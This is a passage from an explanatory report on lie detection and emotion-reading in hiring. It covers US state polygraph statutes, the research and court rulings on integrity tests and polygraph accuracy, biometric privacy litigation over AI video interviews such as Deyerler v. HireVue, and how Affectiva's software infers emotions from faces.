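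New York's law is far narrower. Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 733* (2014) defines the covered device as one that purports to determine truth from "vocal fluctuations or vocal stress", which excludes the ordinary polygraph and software that reads faces. Venable's lawyers described this definition as broad but left out the words about the voice. Within these limits the law is thorough. Recording someone in order to analyse their statements counts as an examination in itself, which largely avoids the argument in *Veazey*. Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 735* (2014) also bars employers from knowingly permitting such a test, even outside the state.

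California's *Labor Code section 432.2* (Public.Law) bars employers from demanding a "polygraph, lie detector or similar test or examination" as a condition of employment, but does not define any of these terms. Employers may ask for a test if they first give written notice of the person's rights. Since the federal Act bans even a request, this permission helps private employers only when a federal exemption applies.

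| State | Device | Purpose | Who is covered | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Any device or written examination | Purporting to help detect deception or judge honesty | Employees and applicants, expressly including applicants to the police | Lawsuit with a minimum award of $500 per violation, triple lost wages and legal fees; criminal fines, and possible jail for repeat offences |
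| New York | Mechanical device or instrument that analyses the voice | Purporting to determine whether statements are true | Employees and applicants, in private firms and in state and local government | Lawsuit for damages; criminal misdemeanour |
| California | Polygraph, lie detector or "similar test" | Not defined | Private-sector employees and applicants | None in the section itself; a dismissed worker can sue for wrongful discharge |

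The New York right to sue comes from a separate provision, the New York State Senate's *Actions for damages* (2014).

Massachusetts also requires every job application to carry a printed notice that lie detector tests are unlawful there. The notice requirement has produced more litigation than the tests. Morgan Lewis, in *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025), counted more than 20 lawsuits filed in a year by one New York law firm, mostly over a missing notice. Other applicants, like Baker, have used the statute against employers that interview with AI.

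Until *McDoniel v. Kavry Management* (2025), no California appeals court had decided whether someone could sue over a dismissal that followed an unlawful polygraph test. In August 2018, thieves took about $70,000 in cash and marijuana from a licensed growing facility in Adelanto. Security cameras filmed them, but their faces were covered. The owner found a polygraph examiner online, and a manager told staff to take the test. Steven McDoniel, an assistant grower who had started that June, received no written notice of his rights. The examiner questioned him for about 20 minutes and told him that he had failed. He took the test again, failed again and lost his job that day.

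In *McDoniel v. Kavry Mgmt., LLC*, the jury awarded McDoniel $100,000 for wrongful termination. The appeals court upheld the award, despite Kavry's argument that breaking the polygraph law could not support a wrongful termination claim because the law protected no fundamental public policy. But the court reversed an award of $228,000 in legal fees and costs, according to the employment lawyer Oncidi (2025), because the statute the trial judge had relied on for the fees took effect after McDoniel's employment ended and so did not apply to him.

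McDoniel did not sue under the federal Act, although a 20-minute test without a written statement of the grounds for suspicion would have failed the Act's conditions for testing in a theft investigation. Kavry's state licence to grow marijuana would not have qualified it for the Act's drug exemption, which requires federal authorisation.

Similar bans exist outside the United States. Ontario's Employment Standards Act gives employees and job applicants the right to refuse a lie detector test and forbids anyone from requesting one. In Australia, the New South Wales Lie Detectors Act 1983 prohibits the use of lie detectors in employment.

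## Scientific verdicts on lie detection, 1990 to 2003

After 1988, many employers replaced the polygraph with written honesty tests. By 1990, according to an estimate on the legal information site FindLaw, about 6,000 organisations were administering up to five million of these tests a year. Employers mostly used them to screen applicants for low-paid jobs, such as convenience store clerk. The tests were cheap because a machine could score them. Some publishers also told firms that testing would help them defend against lawsuits over dangerous hires.

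### What written honesty tests predict

Researchers call integrity tests overt if they ask about dishonesty directly and personality-based if they conceal their purpose. At the request of a House committee, the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence for both kinds. In *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), it concluded that the research did not clearly support or dismiss the claim that the tests predict dishonest behaviour.

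One reason was that test publishers had produced most of the research and independent researchers had not replicated it. Another was that it was hard to establish which applicants were actually honest. Some studies compared test scores with polygraph results, although nobody had shown that the polygraph worked for hiring. Others compared them with applicants' own admissions of past theft, a questionable measure because admitting to a theft is itself honest.

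In the most useful studies, employers gave the test to new employees, hired them whatever their score, and waited to see who was caught stealing. In one study of 3,790 employees, managers later caught 91 stealing. Of those, 75 had failed the test, a sensitivity of 82%. But 2,145 of the other 3,699 employees had also failed, a false positive rate of 58%. Only 75 of the 2,220 people who failed were known thieves, a predictive value of 3.4%.

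An employer could still have gained from this test by hiring only people who passed. Managers caught 1.0% of them stealing, compared with 2.4% of the whole group, so the rate of known theft would have more than halved. But the employer would have turned away 59% of applicants. Managers probably missed many thieves, which makes the test look worse than it was. If they caught only one thief in ten, regardless of test score, about a third of the people who failed would have been thieves.

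The Office of Technology Assessment also worried about honest people who fail repeatedly. Different interviewers make different mistakes, but a reliable test will misjudge the same person each time, so an honest applicant with the wrong profile could be turned down for one job after another. Publishers disliked the review, and Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) argued in *Integrity Testing* that it could mislead businesses and state legislatures about the proper role of the tests.

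The strongest evidence in the publishers' favour came in 1993, when Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 results covering more than 576,000 data points in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. They estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They had corrected this figure upward for statistical problems such as inconsistent ratings by supervisors. The tests also predicted disruptive behaviour in general, including absenteeism and rule-breaking, better than they predicted theft alone.

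A later reanalysis, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012), produced much lower figures. It included only studies that met professional standards, 104 in all, and estimated a corrected correlation of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with misconduct. The misconduct correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct and 0.15 when researchers used company records. For job performance, studies by test publishers gave 0.27 and studies by other researchers gave 0.12.

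The two teams did not settle their disagreement. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that the reanalysis covered only part of the evidence. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies it could obtain met its criteria. Sackett and Schmitt compared the two analyses in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (2012). They doubted that the exclusion of studies explained the gap, but could not identify the cause because neither team had published full details of the results it used.

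A correlation of 0.41 means that scores account for about 17% of the variation in ratings, and a correlation of 0.15 means about 2%. An employer that hires hundreds of people might find the scores useful at either correlation, but neither is high enough to judge one applicant with much confidence.

A score also does not show whether the applicant lied on the test. An applicant who lies skilfully about their habits may pass, and one who truthfully admits to once taking stock home may fail. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, suspected that the personality-based tests all measured conscientiousness, a broad trait that includes dependability and carefulness. Rhode Island's law allows written honesty tests but does not let employers make them the primary basis for a decision.

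### How courts judge scientific evidence

An employer can generally buy an honesty test without proving that it works, but a lawyer who wants to use scientific evidence in court has to persuade a judge that it is sound. The best-known US rule on this came from a case about an early lie detector. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, DC, wanted the psychologist William Marston to testify that a blood pressure test showed Frye was telling the truth. The test, a forerunner of the polygraph, measured systolic blood pressure at intervals during questioning. The trial judge refused to hear Marston, and the appeals court agreed in *Frye v. United States* (1923), holding that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance" in its field.

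The Frye rule leaves the decision largely to experts, but it can be unclear which experts count. Polygraph examiners generally accept the polygraph, while many academic psychologists do not. The rule can also exclude a sound method that is too new to have wide support.

In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* rule in federal courts with the standard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects. Under *Daubert*, the judge decides whether the reasoning behind the evidence is scientifically valid. The judge can consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether there are standards for applying it, and whether the field generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. Several states still use the *Frye* rule. The National Research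 Council noted that courts differed both on whether to admit polygraph evidence and on the test it had to meet.

*United States v. Scheffer* (1998) concerned a military rule of evidence that prohibited all polygraph evidence, whichever side offered it. Edward Scheffer, an airman, was working as an informant for Air Force drug investigators when they asked him for a urine sample. Before the result came back, he took a polygraph test and denied having used drugs since joining the Air Force. The examiner found no deception, but the urine sample tested positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not knowingly taken the drug and wanted to use the polygraph result to support this.

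In United States v. Scheffer (1998), the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the military's ban on polygraph evidence in courts-martial did not violate the defendant's right to present a defence. Justice Thomas wrote that there was "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable" and that the ban was a reasonable way to keep unreliable evidence out of trials. The Court decided only that the doubts were serious enough to let rule-makers exclude the evidence, not that the polygraph fails. Other jurisdictions could decide differently, as New Mexico had by generally admitting it.

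Four of the eight justices in the majority joined only part of Thomas's opinion. Justice Kennedy, writing for them, doubted that a total ban was wise and pointed out that the government was stressing the polygraph's inaccuracy in court while relying on it for important security decisions. The next major scientific review examined that reliance.

### The 2003 review

The National Research Council's 2003 review concentrated on security screening, especially of staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. The reviewers asked government agencies, researchers and polygraph websites for evidence and accepted unpublished work. They found 194 separate studies that compared polygraph results with the truth.

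Staff then checked each study against six minimum criteria. The researchers had to describe the procedure well enough for others to repeat it, establish the truth independently of the test, include both guilty and innocent people, and report enough data to calculate accuracy. The people scoring the charts could not know who was guilty. In experiments, the researchers also had to assign people to the guilty and innocent groups properly. The reviewers relaxed the criteria slightly for six studies and ended up with 57 they could use to estimate accuracy.

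Most of these 57 studies were still weak. On a five-point scale where 1 was best, only 18% scored 2 or better for design quality, and only 9% for relevance to real polygraph testing. The reviewers found no experiments in a real testing programme. Such an experiment could give some employees a real test and others a test with someone else's readings fed into the machine, without telling employees or examiners which was which.

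To compare studies that used different cutoffs, the reviewers calculated an accuracy index for each. It can be read as the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen liar a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory results and 0.89 in seven from real investigations. The share of correct results also depends on the cutoff and on how many of the people tested are lying, so an index of 0.86 does not mean that the test is right 86% of the time.

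Among studies with a false positive rate of about 10%, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. The reviewers thought the medians were too high. Experimenters had tested volunteers who faced no serious consequences, soon after a clear-cut mock crime. Medical tests that do well in such controlled conditions usually do worse in ordinary use. In studies of real investigations, examiners often knew something about the evidence, and researchers often had to rely on confessions to establish guilt. The reviewers concluded that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the people tested had not trained to beat the test.

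They did not extend this conclusion to screening. All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, and only four came close to screening by following a mock crime with more general questions. The best result among those four was an index of 0.90, for a test for espionage and sabotage. But when that test wrongly flagged an honest person, examiners could look for an innocent explanation of the reaction and drop that person from the study. They made no similar search among the liars they had caught, so the procedure removed only false positives.

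The reviewers found only one study of real screening, and it did not meet their criteria. It covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport and gave an accuracy index of 0.81, in the bottom quarter of the results they had collected. Several other studies suggested that examiners could sometimes identify a liar without being able to tell which answer was the lie. An examiner who follows up on the wrong question may get an embarrassed confession to something trivial and close the case.

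Few studies examined whether the test works equally well for different groups. In one set of examinations by trainee examiners, honest Black examinees failed significantly more often than honest white examinees. A later study of 375 examinations found no reliable difference. The reviewers considered the evidence too limited to settle the question.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council illustrated these limits in screening with an example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees, assuming a generous accuracy index of 0.90. An agency can set a suspicious threshold, which flags anyone whose reactions look at all doubtful, or a friendly one, which flags only the most extreme reactions.

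| Step | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies caught | 80% of 10 = 8 | 20% of 10 = 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 16% of 9,990 = 1,598 | 0.39% of 9,990 = 39 |
| Total flagged | 8 + 1,598 = 1,606 | 2 + 39 = 41 |
| Predictive value | 8 ÷ 1,606 = 0.5% | 2 ÷ 41 = 4.9% |
| Loyal employees flagged for each spy caught | about 200 | about 20 |

At the suspicious threshold, the polygraph cannot distinguish the eight spies from the 1,598 loyal employees who also fail the test. At the friendly threshold, it gives the right result for more than 99.5% of employees but misses most of the spies.

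The National Research Council calculated that the number of innocent people an agency flags for each guilty one depends far more on the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty, than on the test's accuracy or threshold. That ratio is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when half are.

Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually check a positive result with a more accurate test. No such test exists for lying. The reviewers concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees, and that an agency that used it anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

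The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening might deter some spies and prompt some people to confess, but found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with a fake one they believe is real. Screening can also do harm if officials trust the results and relax other precautions after an employee passes. A trained spy might be able to pass, since people can deliberately alter every reaction the polygraph records.

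### Replies from polygraph examiners

Examiners have argued that laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy, because a volunteer in a mock theft has much less to fear than a real thief. The theory behind comparison questions gives this argument some support, but higher stakes also increase an innocent person's fear of a false accusation. The National Research Council found no convincing theory or evidence that real stakes make the test more accurate.

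Examiners also cite a 2011 analysis by their trade body, which pooled published studies and estimated accuracy at about 89% for tests about a single event and about 85% for tests covering several issues, the kind used for screening. Even if these figures are right, a test that caught 85% of spies and cleared 85% of loyal employees would flag about 1,500 loyal people in a workforce of 10,000 while catching eight or nine of its ten spies.

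Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the National Research Council's main findings still stood. They also revived a thought experiment that Iacono had published in 1991, about studies that use confessions as ground truth. In a version with round numbers, 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph test that is no better than tossing a coin. Fifty fail, and 20 of those confess when examiners press them. Examiners do not press the fifty who passed, so none of them confesses. A researcher who includes only confirmed cases will then have 20 guilty people, all of whom failed, and will report that the test detects every guilty person.

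*Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), a rebuttal published in the American Polygraph Association's journal, disputed how Iacono had constructed the example. The example does show that a high score in a study built on confessions is weak evidence of accuracy, because a useless test could also get one. It does not prove that real examiners do no better than chance, and they may well do better.

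### Government polygraph tests today

The 1988 Act exempts government employers, and the 2003 review did not end their screening. Congress had told the Department of Energy to revise its programme in light of the review, and the department issued narrower rules in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options for Congress ranging from expanding the tests to abolishing them.

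Other agencies screen much more widely. The CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI give polygraph tests to applicants. The Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010 requires one for applicants to law enforcement jobs at Customs and Border Protection, with limited waivers. In 2017 the Associated Press reported that about two-thirds of the agency's applicants failed. The failure rate alone cannot show whether many applicants had something to hide, the test wrongly failed many honest people, or both. In 2003 the National Research Council had complained that agencies did not collect the data needed to measure the accuracy of their screening.

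In 2025 agencies also used polygraph tests on current staff to find out who was talking to journalists. The Department of Homeland Security tested employees over leaks, and the Pentagon announced a leak investigation that could include polygraphs. The FBI confirmed in April that it was using them for the same purpose. In July The New York Times reported that FBI examiners had asked senior staff whether they had ever said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel.

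Testing employees to find the source of one leak is closer to a specific-incident test than to screening, but if an agency tests hundreds of people to find one leaker, most of those who fail will be innocent. A question about criticising the director is as broad as any screening question, since employees may disagree about what counts as criticism.

Agencies themselves do not always accept polygraph results. In December 2025 Politico reported that the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that protects civilian networks, had failed a polygraph that summer. The Department of Homeland Security called the test "unsanctioned" and placed staff involved in arranging it on leave.

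## Biometric privacy laws and consent to face and voice analysis, from 2008

Lie detector statutes apply to a device because of its purpose, but the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 regulates the capture of certain body measurements whatever the purpose. Legislators were mainly concerned with payment by finger scan rather than hiring. Companies had picked Chicago and other places in the state to test such payments in grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, and legislators worried that people can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint. The law also covers faces and voices, and job applicants later used it against software that analysed their interviews.

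### What the Illinois Act requires

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) limits "biometric identifiers" to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs and writing samples. A polygraph falls outside the Act because it measures breathing, blood pressure and sweat, which are not on the list. The Act also covers "biometric information", meaning anything derived from an identifier and "used to identify an individual".

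Before a private company collects either kind of data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data. It must then obtain a written release, which since 2024 can be an electronic signature. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The company may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it, and may share it only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant.

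None of these duties concerns accuracy. A vendor could comply by publishing a policy and collecting signatures even if its software scored applicants at random, and even a perfect test would not excuse a failure to get consent.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation of the Act can sue. A company that was negligent owes $1,000 or the person's actual losses, whichever is greater, and one that acted intentionally or recklessly owes at least $5,000. The court can also award legal fees. Unlike the federal polygraph law, the Act therefore lets applicants recover money even if they cannot show that a scan cost them a job.

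The Act exempts state and local government, government contractors while doing government work, and financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy law. A vendor may also qualify for the last exemption. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *2025 Year in Review* (2025), a trial judge ruled that verifying customers' identities made Nuance itself a financial institution, and dismissed a case alleging that Nuance had used a voiceprint to identify a financial adviser's client. The client appealed.

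### How much a violation costs

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her teenage son's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. The Illinois Supreme Court let the case proceed although she alleged no further harm. ArentFox Schiff's *Class Action Year in Review* explains that a person can sue over a technical violation even if nobody misused the data.

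In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a case about a restaurant chain that had its staff scan their fingerprints at work, the same court multiplied the possible damages by holding that a new claim arises with every scan. Mondaq's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* recounts White Castle's warning of "annihilative liability" for employers whose staff clock in by fingerprint. In a later case against another employer, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, one worker stood to recover $7.5 million for about 1,500 scans, or $5,000 per scan.

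Illinois legislators responded with an amendment that took effect on August 2, 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and the person can therefore recover at most $5,000. The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending cases. In early 2025 three federal trial judges decided that it did not apply, one after first ruling that it did.

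The Seventh Circuit reversed all three decisions on April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not companies' duties, and that Illinois courts apply changes of that kind to pending cases (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*, 2026). The Illinois Supreme Court has final authority over state law and, as Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) notes, could disagree.

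The amendment matters more for time clocks and for cameras that record workers all day than for job interviews, since an applicant usually records one interview per job. The limit applies to each identifier separately, so an applicant could arguably recover twice if a company analysed both their face and their voice. A lawsuit on behalf of 10,000 applicants would still put at least $10 million at stake.

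### Whether reading an expression counts

Most of these cases involve companies that use a fingerprint or face to identify someone. An employer that uses software to read an applicant's emotions already knows who the applicant is, so lawyers dispute whether measuring a face to judge its expression produces a "scan of face geometry" under the Act.

The text offers some support to each side. The definition of biometric information includes the words "used to identify an individual", but the definition of a biometric identifier does not, so a court could infer that the legislature meant to protect the listed scans however a company uses them. On the other hand, the word "identifier" suggests something that identifies, and the legislature's stated concern was identity theft.

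The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, took the narrower view in June 2024. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a man objected that Facebook had created a "face signature" of him from uploaded photos. The court ruled for Facebook. According to Biometric Update's *Scope and contours of BIPA biometric identifiers and information*, the court held that a biometric identifier "must be a feature that can identify a person". A scan of face geometry that cannot identify anyone is therefore not covered. This reading does not bind courts in Illinois.

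A federal judge in Illinois reached a similar result that month in a case against X, formerly Twitter, over its use of PhotoDNA. This software turns a picture into a code and compares it with the codes of other pictures. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024) reports that the judge dismissed the claim because PhotoDNA does not recognise faces and the code could not identify the person who sued. The ruling is of limited use to vendors of emotion software, because that software has to find and measure a face.

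The closest case is *Wilk v. Brainshark, Inc.* (Northern District of Illinois, 2022). Lori Wilk's employer used Brainshark's software on videos of its sales staff. She alleged that the software scanned facial geometry and analysed each second of a video for the seller's emotions. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2022) reported that Judge Blakey refused to dismiss the case and did not test whether Wilk had described the software accurately.

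Truck drivers have brought similar claims over dashboard cameras that look for signs of tiredness or distraction. Judges let several of these cases proceed, including one against the camera supplier Samsara in 2022. But Samsara's cameras allegedly also identified the drivers, so the case did not test whether the law covers looking for those signs alone. Bloomberg Law's *Driver Drops HMD Trucking Privacy Suit Over Face-Scan Collection* (2025) reported that the parties in another case ended the lawsuit six months after the judge allowed it to proceed.

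In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, a Facebook user sued Meta over voice recordings from Facebook and Messenger. Meta sought summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that it had never used the recordings to identify her. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* quotes the reply of Susan Illston, a federal judge in California: "BIPA applies if it could". In May 2026 Illston found enough evidence for a trial, since Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate probable matches. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

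The capability test could help job applicants, but it leaves unclear whether face measurements must identify a person on their own or can simply be linked to an account. If a link were enough, nearly every interview platform would be covered, because platforms store the applicant's name with the video. But then the name identifies the applicant, and the measurements add nothing. If the measurements must identify the applicant on their own, coverage depends on what the software extracts. The positions of many points on a face might distinguish one applicant from thousands of others, while a count of smiles per minute would not. A vendor that kept only the smile count could still face a claim, because the Act covers capturing a scan as well as storing it.

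### *Deyerler v. HireVue*

In January 2022, six Illinois residents sued HireVue, alleging that its software had captured their facial geometry during interviews for jobs in the state. According to their complaint, the software collected thousands of data points from each interview and used them to assess cognitive ability, personality, emotional intelligence and social aptitude.

HireVue replied that the scoring software was an optional extra that most of its customers did not buy. It said only one of the six plaintiffs, Max Ellithorpe, who had interviewed with a Chicago health insurer, had been scored by it. Judge Daniel considered this evidence only when deciding whether an Illinois court could hear a case against a Utah company. He found it could, and for the rest of the ruling he assumed the complaint's allegations were true.

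In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.* (2024), in the Northern District of Illinois, HireVue argued that the alleged scans were not biometric identifiers. Judge Daniel rejected the argument in one paragraph, citing *Wilk*. He reasoned that the Act lists face geometry and that the applicants' allegation that HireVue had collected it was enough at that stage. He did not have to decide whether assessment alone would count, because the complaint alleged that HireVue used the technology "to identify and assess candidates". He ruled four months before the Ninth Circuit decided *Zellmer*.

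HireVue's other defences fared little better:

- **A more specific law.** HireVue argued that Illinois's 2020 law on AI video interviews had displaced the older Act for such interviews. Daniel found nothing to suggest that the legislature intended this, and held that a company can be subject to both.
- **The exemption for financial institutions.** HireVue claimed this through its contracts with health insurers. Daniel called the argument "apparently novel" and refused to decide it so early.
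- **Possession.** HireVue said that it neither collected nor stored biometric data. The applicants said that it did, and Daniel had to accept their version.
- **Profit.** HireVue won this one. The applicants said it had profited from their data because customers paid for the software, but Daniel held that selling software is different from selling the data.

Daniel decided only that most of the claims could continue, so the law firm Epstein Becker Green overstated the ruling in its headline, *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform*. He refused to dismiss a revised complaint in late 2025. The parties agreed to end the case on January 20, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reported, before any court had examined what HireVue's software measured.

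Applicants who bring a similar case now will have to say more precisely who held the data. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, customers complained that a photo app on their phones created face templates without consent. The Seventh Circuit held that a company possesses or collects biometric data only if it has some control over it. According to a Mayer Brown analysis published by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the court drew a comparison with the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps artists trace a portrait, because the maker does not control the drawing. The customers lost because they had not alleged that Samsung could access, change or use the templates stored on their phones.

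An interview vendor that analyses videos on its own servers is in a weaker position than Samsung, because it does hold the data. The employer may benefit more from the ruling if it receives only a score, as CVS allegedly did, because it can argue that it never controlled the scan. The court assumed, without deciding, that the face templates were biometric identifiers, so it also left open the question about expressions.

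### Texas, Washington and Colorado

Texas protects almost the same list of identifiers and also requires companies to inform people and obtain their consent, though the consent need not be written. But only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. In 2025, Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims under this and other Texas laws. An applicant whose face an employer scanned without permission can only complain to the attorney general, which may not lead to an investigation.

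Washington's 2017 law, which the attorney general also enforces, is much narrower. It covers data that a company uses to identify a specific individual, and it excludes photographs, video and audio recordings and any data generated from them, so it does not cover the typical video interview. Washington's 2023 health privacy law does cover biometric data and allows private lawsuits, but it does not protect people acting in an employment context.

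Colorado amended its general privacy law to cover employers that collect biometric identifiers. Since July 1, 2025, they have needed a written policy and the person's consent. Here too, only the attorney general and local district attorneys can enforce the law. Private lawsuits are scarce outside Illinois, which probably explains why so many of the rulings come from that state. Squire Patton Boggs counted at least 100 proposed class actions under the Illinois Act in 2025.

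### Two interview laws from 2020

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect in January 2020. It applies when an employer asks applicants to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse them, whatever the software measures and whether or not it identifies the applicant. The employer must tell applicants beforehand that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and obtain their consent. The employer may share the videos only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to assess the applicant, and must delete them within 30 days of an applicant's request.

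This requirement comes closer than the biometric law to addressing what the software does, but an employer might satisfy it with a description such as "the software evaluates tone of voice and facial expression to assess enthusiasm" even if the assessment is worthless. The Act also contains no penalties and no express right to sue, which may explain why HireVue wanted it to replace the biometric law. Under a later amendment, employers that rely only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. These reports could reveal discrimination but not whether the scores are valid.

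Maryland's law, in force since October 2020, forbids an employer to use a facial recognition service to create a facial template during a job interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. The waiver must state the applicant's name, the interview date, that the applicant consents, and whether the applicant has read it. But the law defines a facial recognition service as technology for recognising people or persistently tracking them. An employer could argue that this doesn't cover software that only scores expressions, though an applicant could reply that following a face from frame to frame is a form of tracking.

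### Neural data

In 2024 Colorado and California became the first states to add neural data to the sensitive information protected by their consumer privacy laws. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws usually define neural data as information generated by measuring activity in a person's central or peripheral nervous system, such as brain signals recorded by a headband. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system.

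These laws offer workers limited protection. Colorado covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. A headband can estimate concentration without identifying anyone, which raises the same problem as the Illinois face scan. Colorado's general privacy law also excludes employees and job applicants from its definition of a consumer, except in its newer rules on biometric identifiers.

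California's privacy law gives workers and applicants a right to limit how a business uses their sensitive data, but does not generally require the business to ask for consent first. Its definition of neural data excludes information inferred from nonneural sources, so an emotion score derived from a face is not neural data. Skin conductance, which the polygraph measures, is harder to classify because nerves control the sweat glands, but an electrode on a finger measures the sweat and not the nerve signal. California's 2026 ban on collecting neural data at work goes much further than the right to limit use.

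### Agreeing when a job depends on it

Illinois legislators expected employers to make consent compulsory, and allowed it by defining a written release in the biometric law to include "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". Applicants are not yet employees, so an employer may instead need their informed written consent or electronic signature, which could be a box they tick before the interview starts. Neither the biometric law nor the video interview law requires an employer to offer another kind of interview to someone who refuses.

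In 1988 Congress rejected reliance on consent for lie detectors, after hearing that workers who could lose a job by refusing a test were not free to refuse it. The same reasoning seems to apply to software that analyses an applicant's face. An applicant who turns down an interview usually loses the chance of the job, whereas someone who dislikes a photo app's terms can do without the app.

The case for consent is stronger than this comparison suggests, because notice has effects beyond the individual's decision. Written notice lets applicants object to analysis they might not otherwise know about, and tell a union, a journalist or a lawyer. Having to ask for consent can also deter companies from using the analysis. Ferrero (2025) cites a report that Meta disabled some of its filters in Illinois and Texas after lawsuits, and Charfoos and Reed's team at the law firm Paul Hastings believe that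 fear of damages has kept some products out of Illinois. An outright ban would also prevent people from choosing software over an interviewer they expect to be prejudiced.

An applicant can hardly make an informed choice without knowing how often the software is wrong, and none of these laws requires an employer to disclose that. Refusing can also count against an applicant, because if nearly everyone else agrees, an employer may suspect the few who refuse of having something to hide.

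Colorado's 2025 rules let an employer make consent to biometric collection a condition of the job only for certain purposes, such as controlling access to secure places, recording working hours and protecting safety, or for uses that someone in the job would reasonably expect. For other uses, an employer may ask for consent but may not make the job depend on it. Scoring applicants' expressions would probably be hard to fit within the listed purposes, though the rules apply only if the measurements could identify the applicant.

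## Emotion-reading software in hiring and the evidence on whether it works

The consent laws in Illinois, Texas and Maryland do not require vendors to show that their scores mean anything. Still, vendors have published a good deal about how their products work, and researchers have tested the assumptions behind them. Of the two software companies in Brendan Baker's account, Affectiva has documented how it infers emotions from faces, and HireVue has explained why it stopped analysing faces.

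### How software gets from a face to an emotion

In the first of two stages, Affectiva's software looks for facial actions, the small muscle movements catalogued in the Facial Action Coding System, such as a furrowed brow or a raised lip corner. *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the second version of its detector. Trained coders marked the facial actions in about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching commercials. The team trained neural networks on 40,900 of the videos to reproduce the coders' marks and kept 8,200 for testing.

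The detector averaged 0.88 on the test videos, measured by the index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 for the movement that makes a smile and 0.71 for a dropped jaw. These scores measure only whether the software detected a movement that a human coder also saw.

The second stage converts the movements into emotions with a formula. A furrowed brow, lowered lip corners and pressed lips increase the anger score, and raised eyebrows or a smile reduce it. The software scores seven emotions this way and treats a face as neutral if it finds none. Affectiva took the weights from an older scheme by the psychologists Ekman and Friesen, which lists the facial actions that go with each emotion, rather than deriving them by studying angry people. If that scheme is wrong about anger, detecting muscle movements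 more accurately will not correct the error.

Affectiva's published accuracy figures mostly concern the first stage, recognizing facial expressions. *Emotion AI 101* (2017) gives scores above 0.9 for expressions such as smiles and furrowed brows, but no figure for how often people felt the emotion that the software reported. Bishay and colleagues did test the emotion scores, on a public collection of about 550 videos with emotion labels. They left out the clips of conversation because they had not tuned the software for them. Talking moves the lips, jaw and cheeks, and a job interview consists mostly of talking. HireVue had given up facial analysis before the version they tested appeared, but there is little reason to think the earlier one handled speech any better.

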